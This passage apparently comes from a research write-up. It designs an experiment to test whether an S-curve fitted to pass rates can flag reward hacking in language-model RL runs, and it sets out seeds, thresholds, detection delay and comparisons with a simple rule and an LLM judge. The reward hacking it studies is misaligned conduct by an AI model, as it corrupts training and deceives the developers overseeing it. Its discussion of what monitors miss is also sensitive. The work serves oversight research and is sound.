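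Deng and colleagues' dataset would be the quickest place to start, but it does not yet appear to be public. They say they will release it with a future revision of their paper. Both of its sets of runs have open loopholes, so someone would still have to train clean runs with the loopholes closed. Golechha, Black and Bloom have released code and some checkpoints and answers from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, their work at the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers could use that material to test methods that read answers, but testing the curve requires measurements from whole runs.

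The experiment could have the following design:

1. Train 19 clean runs with different seeds and use them to set the threshold, for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.
2. Publish the formula, fitting window, persistence rule and threshold before training anything else.
3. Train 60 new clean runs. If none triggers the alarm, the true false-alarm rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Ten quiet runs would be compatible with a rate as high as 26%.
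4. Train at least 30 runs with open loopholes, including hacks that start early, spread slowly or replace honest passes. If the alarm catches 21 of the 30, the true catch rate probably lies between 51% and 85%.
5. Add clean runs with harmless disturbances, such as a changed length limit or mismatched software.
6. Label the answers at every step with the hidden verifier.

At 28 GPU-hours each, the 109 runs in steps 1, 3 and 4 would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, roughly 1% of the compute for 19 full-size reference runs. The total is low because the models are small and the runs are short. Deng and colleagues' runs averaged about 230 steps, so some runs would need to be longer for the S-curve to bend. A successful result would also need to be confirmed on at least one larger model.

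Where no program can check the true score, people could label the hacks. Wang and colleagues had five authors rate 120 answers on a three-level scale, without knowing which part of the run each came from. All five agreed on 85, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

The results should include the false-alarm rate, the share of hacked runs that the alarm missed, and the *detection delay*, which is the number of steps between the start of hacking and the alarm. A hack share of 50% is a clear marker of the start but very late for a warning, so the results should also include the delay measured from a share of 5%. The hack share at the time of the alarm would show how much hacking the developer could still have prevented.

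A test should also compare the alarm with other methods set to the same false-alarm rate. One should be a rule without a fitted curve, such as an alert whenever the pass rate rises by more than a set amount within 100 steps. If that rule performs as well, the S-curve adds nothing. Another should be a language-model judge that reads a fixed number of answers at each measurement. The fitted curve would be worth using if it raised the alarm earlier than the judge or caught hacks that the judge could not recognise. The second seems more likely, because a judge can flag a hack as soon as it appears in the sample, while the curve can detect hacks only after they have changed the pass rate.
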